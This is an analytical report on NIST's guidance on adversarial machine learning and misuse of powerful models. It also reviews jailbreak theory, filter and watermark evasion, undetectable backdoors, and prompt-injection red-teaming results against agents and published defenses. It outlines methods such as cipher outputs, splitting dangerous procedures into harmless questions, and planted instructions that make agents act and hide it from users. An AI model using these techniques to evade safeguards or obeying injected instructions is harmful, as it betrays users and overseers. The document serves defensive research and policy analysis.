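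An attacker can shift each faint clue by 0.6 in the wrong direction. That is less than the clue's ordinary variation, so nobody would notice, but the average moves from +0.3 to −0.3 and the model is wrong 99.9 percent of the time. A model that uses only the shape is right 90 percent of the time, with or without an attack. The developer has to choose between a model that is 99.9 percent accurate on ordinary images but almost always wrong under attack, and one that is 90 percent accurate in both cases. Vassilev and colleagues mention a similar explanation for adversarial examples, that models rely on features that predict the label but do not match what people perceive.

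It is less clear how general the trade-off is. Vassilev and colleagues call it "inherent" in their discussion of evasion, but later they say only that it "may not" be possible to maximize all the desirable properties at once, and that a full account of the trade-offs is an open research problem. The weaker statement is safer because a proof about one arrangement of clues does not show that every task has that arrangement. People, for example, can read signs with stickers on them without getting worse at reading clean ones. Part of the trade-off may come from current data and training methods rather than from the task.

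Robustness can also conflict with other aims. Vassilev and colleagues report that a model optimized to resist attack may produce less fair outcomes, and that robustness trades off against explainability. A hospital might therefore accept some vulnerability for more accurate diagnoses, while a border agency might accept less accuracy for more robustness.

### Why formal verification does not yet scale

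Randomized smoothing avoids looking inside the network. Formal verification does look inside, and its difficulty grows with the number of parts.

Exact methods such as Reluplex have to rule out every way a permitted change could alter the answer. A common kind of unit in a neural network has two modes: it passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. If the permitted changes could put 100 units into either mode, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. Solvers can dismiss many combinations at once, but the worst case still doubles with every additional unit. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations (unit outputs). Even at that size, the methods worked only on networks trained in a way that limited what they could learn. Vassilev and colleagues still named scale as a main obstacle in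 2025.

Conservative methods such as AI2 avoid this search, but the range of outputs they allow for can be far larger than the true one. For example, if the only known limit is that each layer can at most double a change, the bound after 20 layers is about a million times the original change, even if the real network barely amplifies it. As of 2019, none of these methods had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

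Vassilev and colleagues add that the code of AI systems changes quickly. A proof covers one set of parameters, so a company that updates its model every month would have to verify it every month. They expect the future of verification to depend on business costs as well as technical progress.

Language models raise a further problem, because a solver needs an exact statement to check, such as "no change smaller than 0.5 alters the label." A requirement like "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" is not exact, since whether a model meets it depends on the meaning of every possible answer and on what the reader already knows.

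### Behavior that training reduces but does not remove

For language models, the results that Vassilev and colleagues cite mostly establish what defenses cannot do. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) contains the best developed of these results. It concerns alignment, the training that makes a model's behavior match what its developer wants.

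Wolf and colleagues treat a language model as a probability distribution over text and write it as a mixture:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is a component that behaves badly, P₊ is one that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad one before anybody enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. A prompt *s* then changes the weights, because text that is typical of the bad component is evidence that the bad component is producing the conversation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model continues in the bad manner are

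[α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)]

Taking logarithms turns the product of the two factors into a sum, so each sentence of the prompt adds its own contribution. Suppose every sentence adds exactly 1 to the log-odds. If α is one in a thousand, the log-odds start at about −6.9, so seven sentences bring the two components level and ten make the bad one about 20 times more likely. If the developer trains the model further and cuts α to one in a million, the log-odds start at −13.8 and 14 sentences bring the components level. After this thousandfold improvement, the attacker needs only about seven more sentences.

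The theorem of Wolf and colleagues agrees with this. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad behavior) to +1 (very good). β is the minimum average amount by which a sentence from the bad component shifts the log-odds. Under their assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score within ε of the bad component's level, or lower, and its length in sentences is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

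The bad share α enters only through its logarithm, so cutting it a thousandfold adds (log 1000)/β sentences, or 6.9 when β is 1.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated these quantities for Meta's openly available Llama models. They put β between 5 and 20 and log 1/α between 18 and 30, which corresponds to a bad share between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives these lengths:

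| Bad share α | Sentences if β = 1 | Sentences if β = 5 | Sentences if β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| One in a million | 17.5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| One in a billion | 24.4 | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| One in a trillion | 31.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

At the estimated values of β, an attacker can offset a thousandfold cut in bad behavior by adding between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences to the prompt. Wolf and colleagues suggest limiting prompt length as a possible guardrail in theory, but the limit would have to be so strict that the model would be of little use.

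They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had trained with human feedback to behave well. Nobody can extract the true bad component from a model, so they trained a copy to display the opposite of agreeableness as a substitute. They then prompted the original with text from the copy. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they calculated from the fitted α and β. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it tested only two attitudes, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so it does not show that three sentences would extract instructions for a weapon.

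β was about five times smaller for the version of the model without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training with human feedback makes bad behavior rarer but also easier to separate from good behavior, and so easier to elicit. If training cut α from one in a thousand to one in a billion but raised β from 4 to 20, the guaranteed prompt length would fall from 2.6 sentences to 1.2, and the safety-trained model would be easier to attack. They leave this as an open question.

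The theorem assumes that the bad component behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good component however long the prompt becomes. Vassilev and colleagues leave out these conditions when they write that as long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behavior, there are prompts that trigger it. Their summary is too broad, because a model could produce a forbidden sentence once in a million answers, at random, and no prompt would make it more likely. The output of real language models depends heavily on context, so the theorem is probably a better guide to them than this counterexample, but it remains a result about a mathematical description of them.

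Wolf and colleagues extended the theorem to several common protections. If the operator begins every conversation with instructions to behave well, the prompt length that guarantees a failure grows in proportion to the length of those instructions. The model's own refusals count as evidence for the good component, so an attacker who starts with a short, blunt request needs more text in total. If a developer has the model write *n* answers and shows only the best, the attacker has to make all *n* bad, which adds (log *n*)/β sentences to the prompt. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds 4.6 sentences when β is 1, and about one when β is 5.

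Selecting the best answer is otherwise a strong method. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the greatest improvement that alignment can achieve for a given KL divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In tests on a safety dataset and on text summaries, choosing the best of *N* answers came close to this limit. The calculation assumes an ideal way of scoring answers and does not include an attacker, so it does not affect the theorem of Wolf and colleagues. Together, though, the two results suggest that a method can be nearly as good as possible on average and still require an attacker to write only a few more sentences.

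### Detectors, filters, watermarks and backdoors

A developer who cannot train bad behavior out of a model may try to detect attacks or bad outputs instead. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical limits on detection too, but only some of these are impossibility results.

Florian Tramèr showed how to turn a system that rejects suspicious images into a classifier that never rejects anything. Suppose the system accepts and correctly labels every genuine image, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within a distance *r* of a genuine one. Given an image, the new classifier searches all images within *r*/2 for one that the system accepts, and copies its label. If an attacker has changed a genuine image by less than *r*/2, the search must succeed, because the genuine image is within range. Any accepted image it finds lies within *r* of the genuine one, so its label is correct.

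A good detector therefore implies a good classifier that withstands changes half as large. The search would take far too long on real images, so the argument does not produce a usable classifier, and Tramèr's title calls detection "(nearly)" as hard as classification. Vassilev and colleagues call the two equivalent, which is a slightly stronger claim. The result does not prove that detectors must fail, but it gives buyers a reason to doubt any company that claims to detect all large adversarial changes, because that claim implies the existence of a kind of robust classifier that researchers have tried and failed to build for a decade.

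Detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as an X-ray given to a model trained only on photographs, has a different limit. Vassilev and colleagues report that Zhen Fang and colleagues proved an impossibility result for cases where familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. If the same image could have come from either source, no rule can always classify it correctly. When the two distributions share 20 percent of their probability, the rates of false alarms and missed cases must add up to at least 20 percent, however much computing the detector uses. This limit does not apply when the two kinds of data do not overlap.

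Attackers can choose the form of the answers that a chatbot's filters examine. Vassilev and colleagues cite David Glukhov and colleagues for the finding that detection by a model cannot prevent all impermissible outputs. For example, a user could ask the chatbot to answer in a cipher, so that a filter with access only to the output would have to judge a string of meaningless characters. The operator could block everything the filter cannot read, but that would also block some legitimate uses. The user could then split a dangerous procedure into ten ordinary chemistry questions, each with a harmless answer, and assemble the parts afterwards. Inspecting single answers will not catch this, because the harm is in the combination. Filters can still stop people who ask directly.

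Vassilev and colleagues cite *Watermarks in the Sand*, by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, among the impossibility results for widely used defenses. Its subtitle limits the claim to "strong" watermarking. A watermark in the wording of a text has to survive changes to that wording. An attacker who can make small edits, and can tell whether each one preserves the text's quality, can keep editing until little of the original phrasing is left, which also removes the mark. A watermark may still identify the output of people who do not try to remove it.

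In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues cite a way to plant backdoors, or Trojans, in a model, introduced by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, and call these Trojans "information-theoretically undetectable". Testing alone has little chance of finding a well-designed trigger. If the trigger is a secret pattern of 128 bits, each random guess has about one chance in 10³⁸ of matching it. A tester with unlimited computing power could try every pattern, however, so this simple backdoor would fail the strict information-theoretic standard, which allows for such a tester. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term loosely for cryptography, so their phrase is weak evidence that the Trojans meet that standard. They say the danger depends on someone showing that the attack is practical. If it is, a customer could not rely on inspecting a purchased model and would have to trust the people who made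 it, so Vassilev and colleagues stress protection against insiders at suppliers.

### From the existence of an attack to its cost

Most of these results show that an attack exists but do not measure how much work it takes to find. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 words, so an attacker guessing at random might never find one that works.

Wolf and colleagues proved, however, that in their setting most prompts drawn from the bad component succeed once they are long enough. With the values they measured for agreeableness, about five sentences are enough for nine prompts in ten. The attacker needs a source of such text, which Wolf and colleagues made by giving a model extra training. Anyone can do the same with a model whose parameters are public. This is harder for an outsider when a company keeps the model on its own servers, though attackers can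 sometimes develop a prompt on a public model and use it on a private one.

The results also apply to different parts of a system. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues covers a fixed model that receives and produces text. It does not cover an operator who bans an account after three suspicious requests, or a system that never lets the model send email. Results about filters do cover one part of the surrounding system, but no result that Vassilev and colleagues cite shows that a designer can't limit what a compromised model can do. This supports their advice to treat models as untrusted, at least where the harm comes from a model's actions.

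Vassilev and colleagues still see value in testing despite the theory, because it increases the effort an attack requires. The theorems they cite allow for this, since none gives a minimum or maximum for the effort needed to find a successful attack. For the same reason, none shows that testing has increased that effort enough. A developer can support that claim only by measuring how long capable attackers take to succeed.

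## What does the misuse guidance say about safeguards on powerful models?

In AI 800-1, its draft guidance on misuse, NIST asks developers to have capable people attack a model's safeguards and to record the results. This testing is part of a process that has seven objectives in the second draft: identify potential misuse, plan how to manage it, protect the model from unauthorized access, measure the risk, mitigate it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose how the developer does all this. Under each objective, NIST suggests practices and lists records that would show whether a developer had followed them.

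NIST also describes seven challenges that make the objectives hard to meet. General-purpose models have uses that their developers never considered, and nobody can reliably predict a dangerous capability from a model's size or training data. Harm depends on things other than the model, such as laboratory equipment, and a criminal may already have a better tool. Testers may lack a real attacker's time and resources, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical. Good test results may not carry over to real conditions. Few people have the expertise to judge weapons risks, and they may have to keep what they know secret. The seventh challenge concerns the safeguards.

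### Brittle safeguards and immature tests

NIST calls safeguards "often brittle" and the methods for evaluating them "nascent". A brittle safeguard works on the requests its developer expected and fails when an attacker changes a detail. For example, NIST says that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply if the attacker reframes the request or adds text to it. It cites one published attack that hides the harmful question among others in several languages, and another that uses a program to compute a string of characters to add to the end of the request.

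NIST also writes that few techniques exist for testing whether a safeguard is adequate under real-world conditions. With good tests, a developer could tolerate a brittle safeguard, because it could measure the weakness and restrict the model accordingly. Without them, the developer does not know how much risk remains after adding the safeguard.

NIST warns in both drafts that its practices "cannot guarantee" that nobody will misuse a model. In the second draft, it added a footnote saying that the state of the science may make some objectives difficult to achieve fully, in which case the practices may mainly help a developer move closer to them. A company could therefore carry out every practice listed under "Mitigate misuse risk before deployments" and still not have mitigated the risk. NIST does not name these objectives, but measurement and mitigation are the most likely ones, since both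 depend on knowing how well safeguards work.

### Marginal risk

NIST asks developers to assess a model's marginal risk, which is the "additional or novel" risk it creates compared with the tools that malicious people already have. For example, a chatbot that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

In the appendix on cyberattacks, NIST shows how to put a number on this. Write *B* for the yearly harm from some kind of attack before the new model arrives. Suppose that the model automates a task that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time. Each attack now takes 0.8 of the time it did, so the attacker can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. The harm rises to 1.25*B*, and the marginal risk is 0.25*B*. More generally, automating a share *s* of the work adds

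*B* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

The added harm grows faster than the share of work automated. Automating half the work adds 1*B*, and automating 80 percent adds 4*B*. NIST says real effects are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which lowers the total, or cheaper attacks may attract more attackers, which raises it.

The model could also increase the share of attacks that succeed or the number of people able to attempt them. For rare disasters, NIST suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If a model raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, the marginal risk is $100 million a year.

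The comparison shows what a model changes, but its baseline rises as earlier models increase the harm already possible. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model raises the harm by 10 percent over the level its predecessors made possible. Every company can truthfully report a marginal risk of 10 percent, while the total harm has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. NIST tells developers to update their estimates as conditions change, but it does not fix a date for the baseline or ask anyone to add up the increases.

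### What to measure before release

Under Objective 4, NIST asks developers to measure both what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. To measure capabilities, it suggests starting with quick automated tests on tasks easier than the harmful one. If the model fails an easy test, it will probably fail the harder task too. Passing is only weak evidence that it can do the harmful task, so the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. NIST notes that advanced models often match human experts on the easy tests in chemistry and biology, which makes those tests less useful for ruling out danger.

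An uplift study is more informative. Researchers compare a group of people who attempt a task with the model's help to a group who attempt it without. To avoid making anything dangerous, they can use a safe substitute, such as a harmless virus that is technically similar to a harmful one. NIST says such studies need enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. If 20 novices use the model and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. NIST also advises researchers to look closely at the best performers, because a few very successful participants may represent a serious risk even when the average gain is small.

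Evaluators should get the best performance they can out of the model, for instance by improving the prompts, adding software tools or training it further, which is called elicitation. Without it, the results depend on the testers' skill as well as the model's. If a real attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should account for the difference when interpreting the results.

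The main method for testing safeguards is red teaming. NIST wants the team to know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. Any substitute task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, and the developer can make up for limited time by giving the team more access or splitting a hard task into parts. These measures make the test harder for the safeguard to pass, so it is less likely to seem strong only because the testers were limited. NIST also suggests testing the model with and without its safeguards to show how much they contribute.

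The developer should choose a measure of success for the red team and record the team's resources, level of access and time. NIST does not prescribe the measure, though the time to the first successful jailbreak would be an obvious choice.

### When to hold back a release

Because safeguards can be weak, in Objective 5 NIST advises developers to establish that a safeguard works before relying on it, for example through red teaming or by observing how similar safeguards perform on models already in use. Developers should then estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If they cannot adequately manage that risk, NIST advises them to decide whether to modify or delay the release. They could add safeguards, take more time to measure the risk, or give fewer people access to the model.

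NIST also suggests a margin of safety, an allowance for the difference between measured and actual risk. The margin should be larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. One reason for the margin is that attackers keep learning how to get more out of a model and around its safeguards after its release.

As in AI 100-2, NIST lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so two companies with the same test results could make opposite decisions about a release and both follow the guidance.

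In Appendix B, NIST lists mitigations, including filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, blocking suspicious requests and restricting access. The developer can offer the model through an API, a connection to its own servers, before letting anyone download the weights (the model's parameters). Once the weights are widely available, the developer can do very little to withdraw them or stop people from modifying them. If no combination of measures is enough, it may be appropriate to delay developing the model.

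In its appendix on chemical and biological risks, NIST sorts model capabilities by how much legitimate use they have and suggests tighter access for the more dangerous ones. Help with literature reviews might require only an identity check and monitoring, while help with laboratory work might also require proof that the user belongs to an institution. Help with spreading a toxic agent has almost no legitimate use and may require highly restricted access.

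NIST explains why filtering the training data is not enough on its own. A model may apply what it learned in one area of biology to another, and a thief who has the weights can train it on the removed material. Filtering also deprives legitimate researchers of a useful tool.

NIST says in the same appendix that chemical and biological risks can require highly effective mitigations from the first day of release. A developer with brittle safeguards would find that hard to achieve without relying heavily on controlling who can use the model. NIST writes that basic API restrictions and user verification can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated people, but it does not claim that they would keep out a well-funded state.

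### What to monitor afterwards

Objective 6 covers the misuse that earlier measures fail to prevent. NIST recommends that developers monitor their APIs, hosting platforms and other channels, using cheap automated detection first and human review for the cases it flags. Red teams should test the detectors. NIST also asks for a plan for responding to incidents, ways for employees and the public to report misuse, rewards for people who find flaws, and a promise not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith.

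Monitoring can help against users who split a harmful procedure into innocent-looking questions, because a system that tracks an account over several days may detect the pattern. This works only while the model stays on the company's servers, since the developer cannot monitor copies that people download and run on their own machines. NIST suggests that developers of open models keep a channel for learning about misuse and work with hosting platforms against harmful versions. Developers can use what they learn in preparing the next release, but they cannot recall the current one.

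### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company plans a model that it expects to be good at finding software flaws, which defenders want to repair and attackers want to exploit. The appendix on cyber misuse gives enough detail to follow such a model through all seven objectives.

The company starts by looking at how people have used similar models. It then writes threat profiles that describe who might misuse the model, for what purpose and how the model would help. A ransomware gang and a foreign intelligence service would need separate profiles because the gang might lack the skill to find new flaws, while the service might have the skill but too few staff. Next, the company estimates the baseline. If ransomware of this kind costs its victims $1 billion a year and the model would automate 20 percent of the attackers' work, the formula gives a marginal risk of $250 million a year.

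In its plan, the company decides which safeguards each level of capability calls for and what it will do if testing shows they are inadequate. It also considers theft, because someone who steals the weights escapes every safeguard on the company's servers. NIST notes that the thieves could include state hackers. If the company's safety case depends on keeping the model secret, NIST recommends that it develop the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorized access. If it learns that this risk has increased, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

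Cyber skills are easier to test than biological ones because the company can set up a real but isolated computer network and see whether the model breaks in. Many evaluators also use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Puzzle scores do not directly predict success in real attacks, because the programs are small and the puzzles are designed to be solvable. The scores are more useful for comparing models. If the new model scores lower than publicly available models, it is unlikely to be much better than they are at finding real flaws.

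The number of attempts a test allows also affects its result. NIST points out that an attacker may be able to try many times, for example against a copy of the target's software on his own machine. A model that succeeds in only 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. Reporting only the 5 percent would greatly understate this risk. The model may also have seen solutions to public puzzles in training, so NIST suggests private tests to reduce this problem.

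Refusal training is of limited help here because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send the same code with the same question. NIST accepts that developers may be unable to block the criminal without also blocking some legitimate users. Instead, developers could release the model to verified defenders first, so that they can repair flaws before attackers find them. NIST warns against expecting too much from this approach, since organizations are slow to install repairs and many old systems can no longer receive them.

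After a wider release, the company can monitor accounts for signs of an attack, though security researchers may look much like attackers. It can also look for misuse in online forums and security advisories. Finally, it publishes its methods and results, leaving out details that would make the safeguards ineffective.

The estimate of the remaining risk depends heavily on what share of the added attacks the safeguards stop. If they stop 90 percent, $25 million of the $250 million remains, compared with $125 million if they stop half. Of the numbers in the estimate, this share is the one developers have the fewest reliable ways to measure.

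### What changed between the drafts

In July 2024, NIST listed immature safeguard tests as a challenge but did not call the safeguards themselves brittle. Six months later, it was more critical of safeguards but relaxed some of its advice about them.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State of safeguards | Few effective ways to evaluate them | The same, and safeguards are often brittle |
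| Unacceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile | Consider the organization's risk tolerance |
| Red team's findings | Verify that a well-resourced team cannot misuse the model before judging misuse unlikely | Evaluate whether such a team can misuse it |
| Red team's members | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |
| Release | Only if the developer adequately manages the risk; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | If the developer cannot adequately manage the risk, consider modifying or delaying |
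| Margin of safety | Between estimated risk and the developer's tolerance | Between estimated risk and real-world risk |
| Last resort | Do not develop the model at all | Delay development |

NIST changed the margin of safety between drafts. In the first draft, a developer with a stated limit could promise to stay a certain distance below it. In the second, the margin corrects for measurement errors, and a developer could apply it without having a limit. NIST still asks developers to document that a release was within their risk tolerance, which is a weaker link to a limit.

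The second draft also asks evaluators to maximize a system's performance on the task, where the first asked only that they test systems "reasonably optimized" for it. NIST added the appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks, which lengthened the document from a little over 20 pages to more than 60.

The softer rules on release might be justified because a precise threshold may create false confidence if nobody can measure residual risk well. But a company that cannot tell whether its safeguards work also has less reason to release a dangerous model, and NIST treats uncertainty as a reason for more caution in its advice on margins of safety. The second draft would be more consistent if its default had become stricter as its description of safeguards became more pessimistic.

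### What the commenters wanted

Comments on the first draft were due on 9 September 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). Industry groups worried mainly that NIST was asking for things nobody yet knew how to do.

SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 software and information companies, said the methods for understanding and mitigating misuse risk were still in their infancy. It asked NIST to provide technical guidance for each practice, or to label the practice "aspirational" if no such guidance existed. The document is voluntary, but lawmakers had begun to write NIST guidance into law, as in Colorado, and SIIA was concerned that an unproven practice could become a legal duty that no company could meet.

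SIIA objected most strongly to Objective 5. It predicted that others would expect companies to reduce the possibility of harm to zero, even though companies would set their own tolerance for risk. Developers of open models would find this hardest, because they have less control over how people use their models. SIIA therefore supported a marginal risk approach, which would keep open models from facing stricter limits than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It also feared that detailed public reports on safeguards could guide attackers.

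The argument about unproven practices is fair, since rules that no one can follow don't protect people. But if NIST called the evaluation of safeguards aspirational, a company might treat it as optional and release the model anyway. The lack of a good test could equally be a reason to limit access to the model.

NIST took up part of the request. In the second draft, it includes the footnote about the state of the science and tells developers to allow for the immaturity of their measurements, but it does not label individual practices. NIST also removed the word "aspirational", which the first draft had used once, to define an objective as an "aspirational" outcome. The second draft calls it a "target" outcome. NIST expanded its advice on marginal risk, open models and companies further along the supply chain, all of which SIIA had raised. The AI Alliance, an association that promotes open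 AI development, also sent comments. It later announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, but did not name them in the announcement.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked NIST in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) to separate predictable risks from those that depend on context, and to address misuse that spreads through networks of AI agents. It also asked for a mechanism for reporting incidents. NIST's first draft had already recommended that companies report misuse to incident databases, and NIST kept a version of that advice. The second draft discusses agents that automate cyberattacks, but not harm that spreads from one agent to another.

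Groups concerned with safety and civil liberties wanted NIST to cover more risks and bring in more outside scrutiny. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It also saw a need for later guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Safeguards against malicious users do little to prevent these harms. NIST kept accidents outside the scope of the second draft.

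In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the objectives to follow a model's lifecycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. NIST kept the seven objectives but added a diagram that matches them to stages of the lifecycle.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, commented on both drafts. It called the second a marked improvement and praised NIST for including actors other than developers. It also asked NIST to encourage developers to consult independent experts when writing threat profiles and designing tests, include such experts in red teams, and give independent evaluators access before release. It argued that employees, unlike outsiders, have a strong interest in the result of a risk assessment. Its red-team proposal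 would restore much of what NIST had recommended in July 2024.

CDT also asked that monitoring not require companies to read users' conversations indiscriminately. It recommended techniques that show a developer only anonymous, aggregated information about prompts. From this information, a company can learn that many users have started asking for phishing emails, but it needs some check on individual accounts to block the people responsible. NIST suggests an automated check that sends only flagged conversations to a human reviewer, which is a compromise between protecting privacy and blocking misuse.

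### The draft after March 2025

AI 800-1 appears to have still been a second public draft on 27 March 2026, a year after the second comment period closed on 15 March 2025. NIST had last updated its announcement of the draft on 4 February 2025 and was still inviting comments there by the expired deadline. It had not announced a final version, a replacement or a withdrawal on that page. Nor had it explained the delay or answered CDT's requests for independent evaluators and more private monitoring. It is unclear from the page whether NIST still intends to finish the document.

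## Do later tests bear the caveats out?

Two days after NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1, its testers published an experiment in which a model that resisted older attacks well failed badly against new ones. Much larger tests followed in 2025 and 2026, and attackers succeeded in most of them, as a buyer who had read NIST's documents would expect. Over the same period, the best models became much harder to hijack. The strongest and weakest models now differ widely, which a general warning about "defenses" does not show.

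### NIST's own hijacking test

CAISI described the experiment in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published on 17 January 2025, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute. The staff tested agents built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best models at resisting agent hijacking. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich in which an agent works with simulated office, travel, chat and banking tools. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out instructions planted in the data it reads.

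The strongest of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random part of the office tasks and measured them on the rest, so a high score could not come from fitting an attack to one task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, although the team had not developed them there.

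The 11 percent figure was accurate for old attacks, which the October version resisted much better than the previous version did. But a real attacker can look for weaknesses specific to the new version, and anyone who took 11 percent as the risk of using the model would have underestimated it by a factor of about seven.

An average success rate can also mislead. Across five malicious tasks the average was 57 percent, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and some succeeded far more often than others. Getting the agent to run the malicious program was one of the more reliable attacks and one of the most damaging.

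When the staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of working, 25 attempts would almost always have been enough. The average stayed lower because some attacks hardly ever worked, however often the staff tried them. The experiment covered one model in a simulated setting, and Anthropic has since replaced it several times.

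### Published defenses under new attacks

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses published by other researchers, most of whom had reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had broken defenses for image classifiers years earlier, and others worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For each defense, the team picked the attack they thought most likely to work. They used automated methods with a lot of computing power and ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

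| Kind of defense | Names | Success of attacks built for it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% for the first two (as low as 1% with standard attacks); up to 98% for RPO |
| Further training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%; every case tested; 96% (2% with standard attacks) |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% for the first three; 71% for PIGuard |
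| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case tested; 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The hidden checks rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for example, tells a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, Data Sentinel treats that as a sign of tampering.

The percentages are not comparable across rows, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test and those tests differ. As with the older broken defenses, the percentages are also not a general failure rate, although the 12 defenses cover a wide range of techniques. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with large resources. They wrote that they were studying only whether a defense is effective, not how hard it is to break.

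Human attackers still did better than the automated one. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. A company that tests its product only with an automated attacker would therefore probably miss some attacks that a large group of people would find.

Nasr and colleagues agree with Vassilev and colleagues about filters. Combining several filters did not stop the new attacks, but filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attackers. Nasr and colleagues also argue that an evaluation can never prove a defense robust, because evaluators can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. This is a stricter version of what NIST means by "empirical".

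### The public competition

The largest test of agent hijacking with a government role is a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan ran on its website. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it, and CAISI contributed to the methods of analysis. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, about 3 percent of attempts.

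In 18 of the 41 scenarios the agent used tools such as shopping or home-control software, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. The attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and kept it out of its final answer to the user. For example, one attack required the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

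The participants broke every model at least once, but their success rates differed greatly between models. The average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate.

| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% | 77 |
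| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% | 12 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 also did notably better than most. The other models tested were xAI's Grok 4, two of Amazon's Nova models, DeepSeek V3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, and SecAlign 70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection. SecAlign was still not among the strongest models. The organizers kept up to nine successful attacks per model and scenario for re-testing, which gave them 217 against SecAlign and 44 against Claude Opus 4.5, although SecAlign faced fewer scenarios.

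Attackers hijacked Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario those models faced, and Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 (excluding four pilot scenarios). Models that scored better on a test of difficult science questions were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (*r* = −0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

The organizers then re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. On Opus 4.5, 2.5 percent worked, compared with 53 percent on Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow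 instructions.

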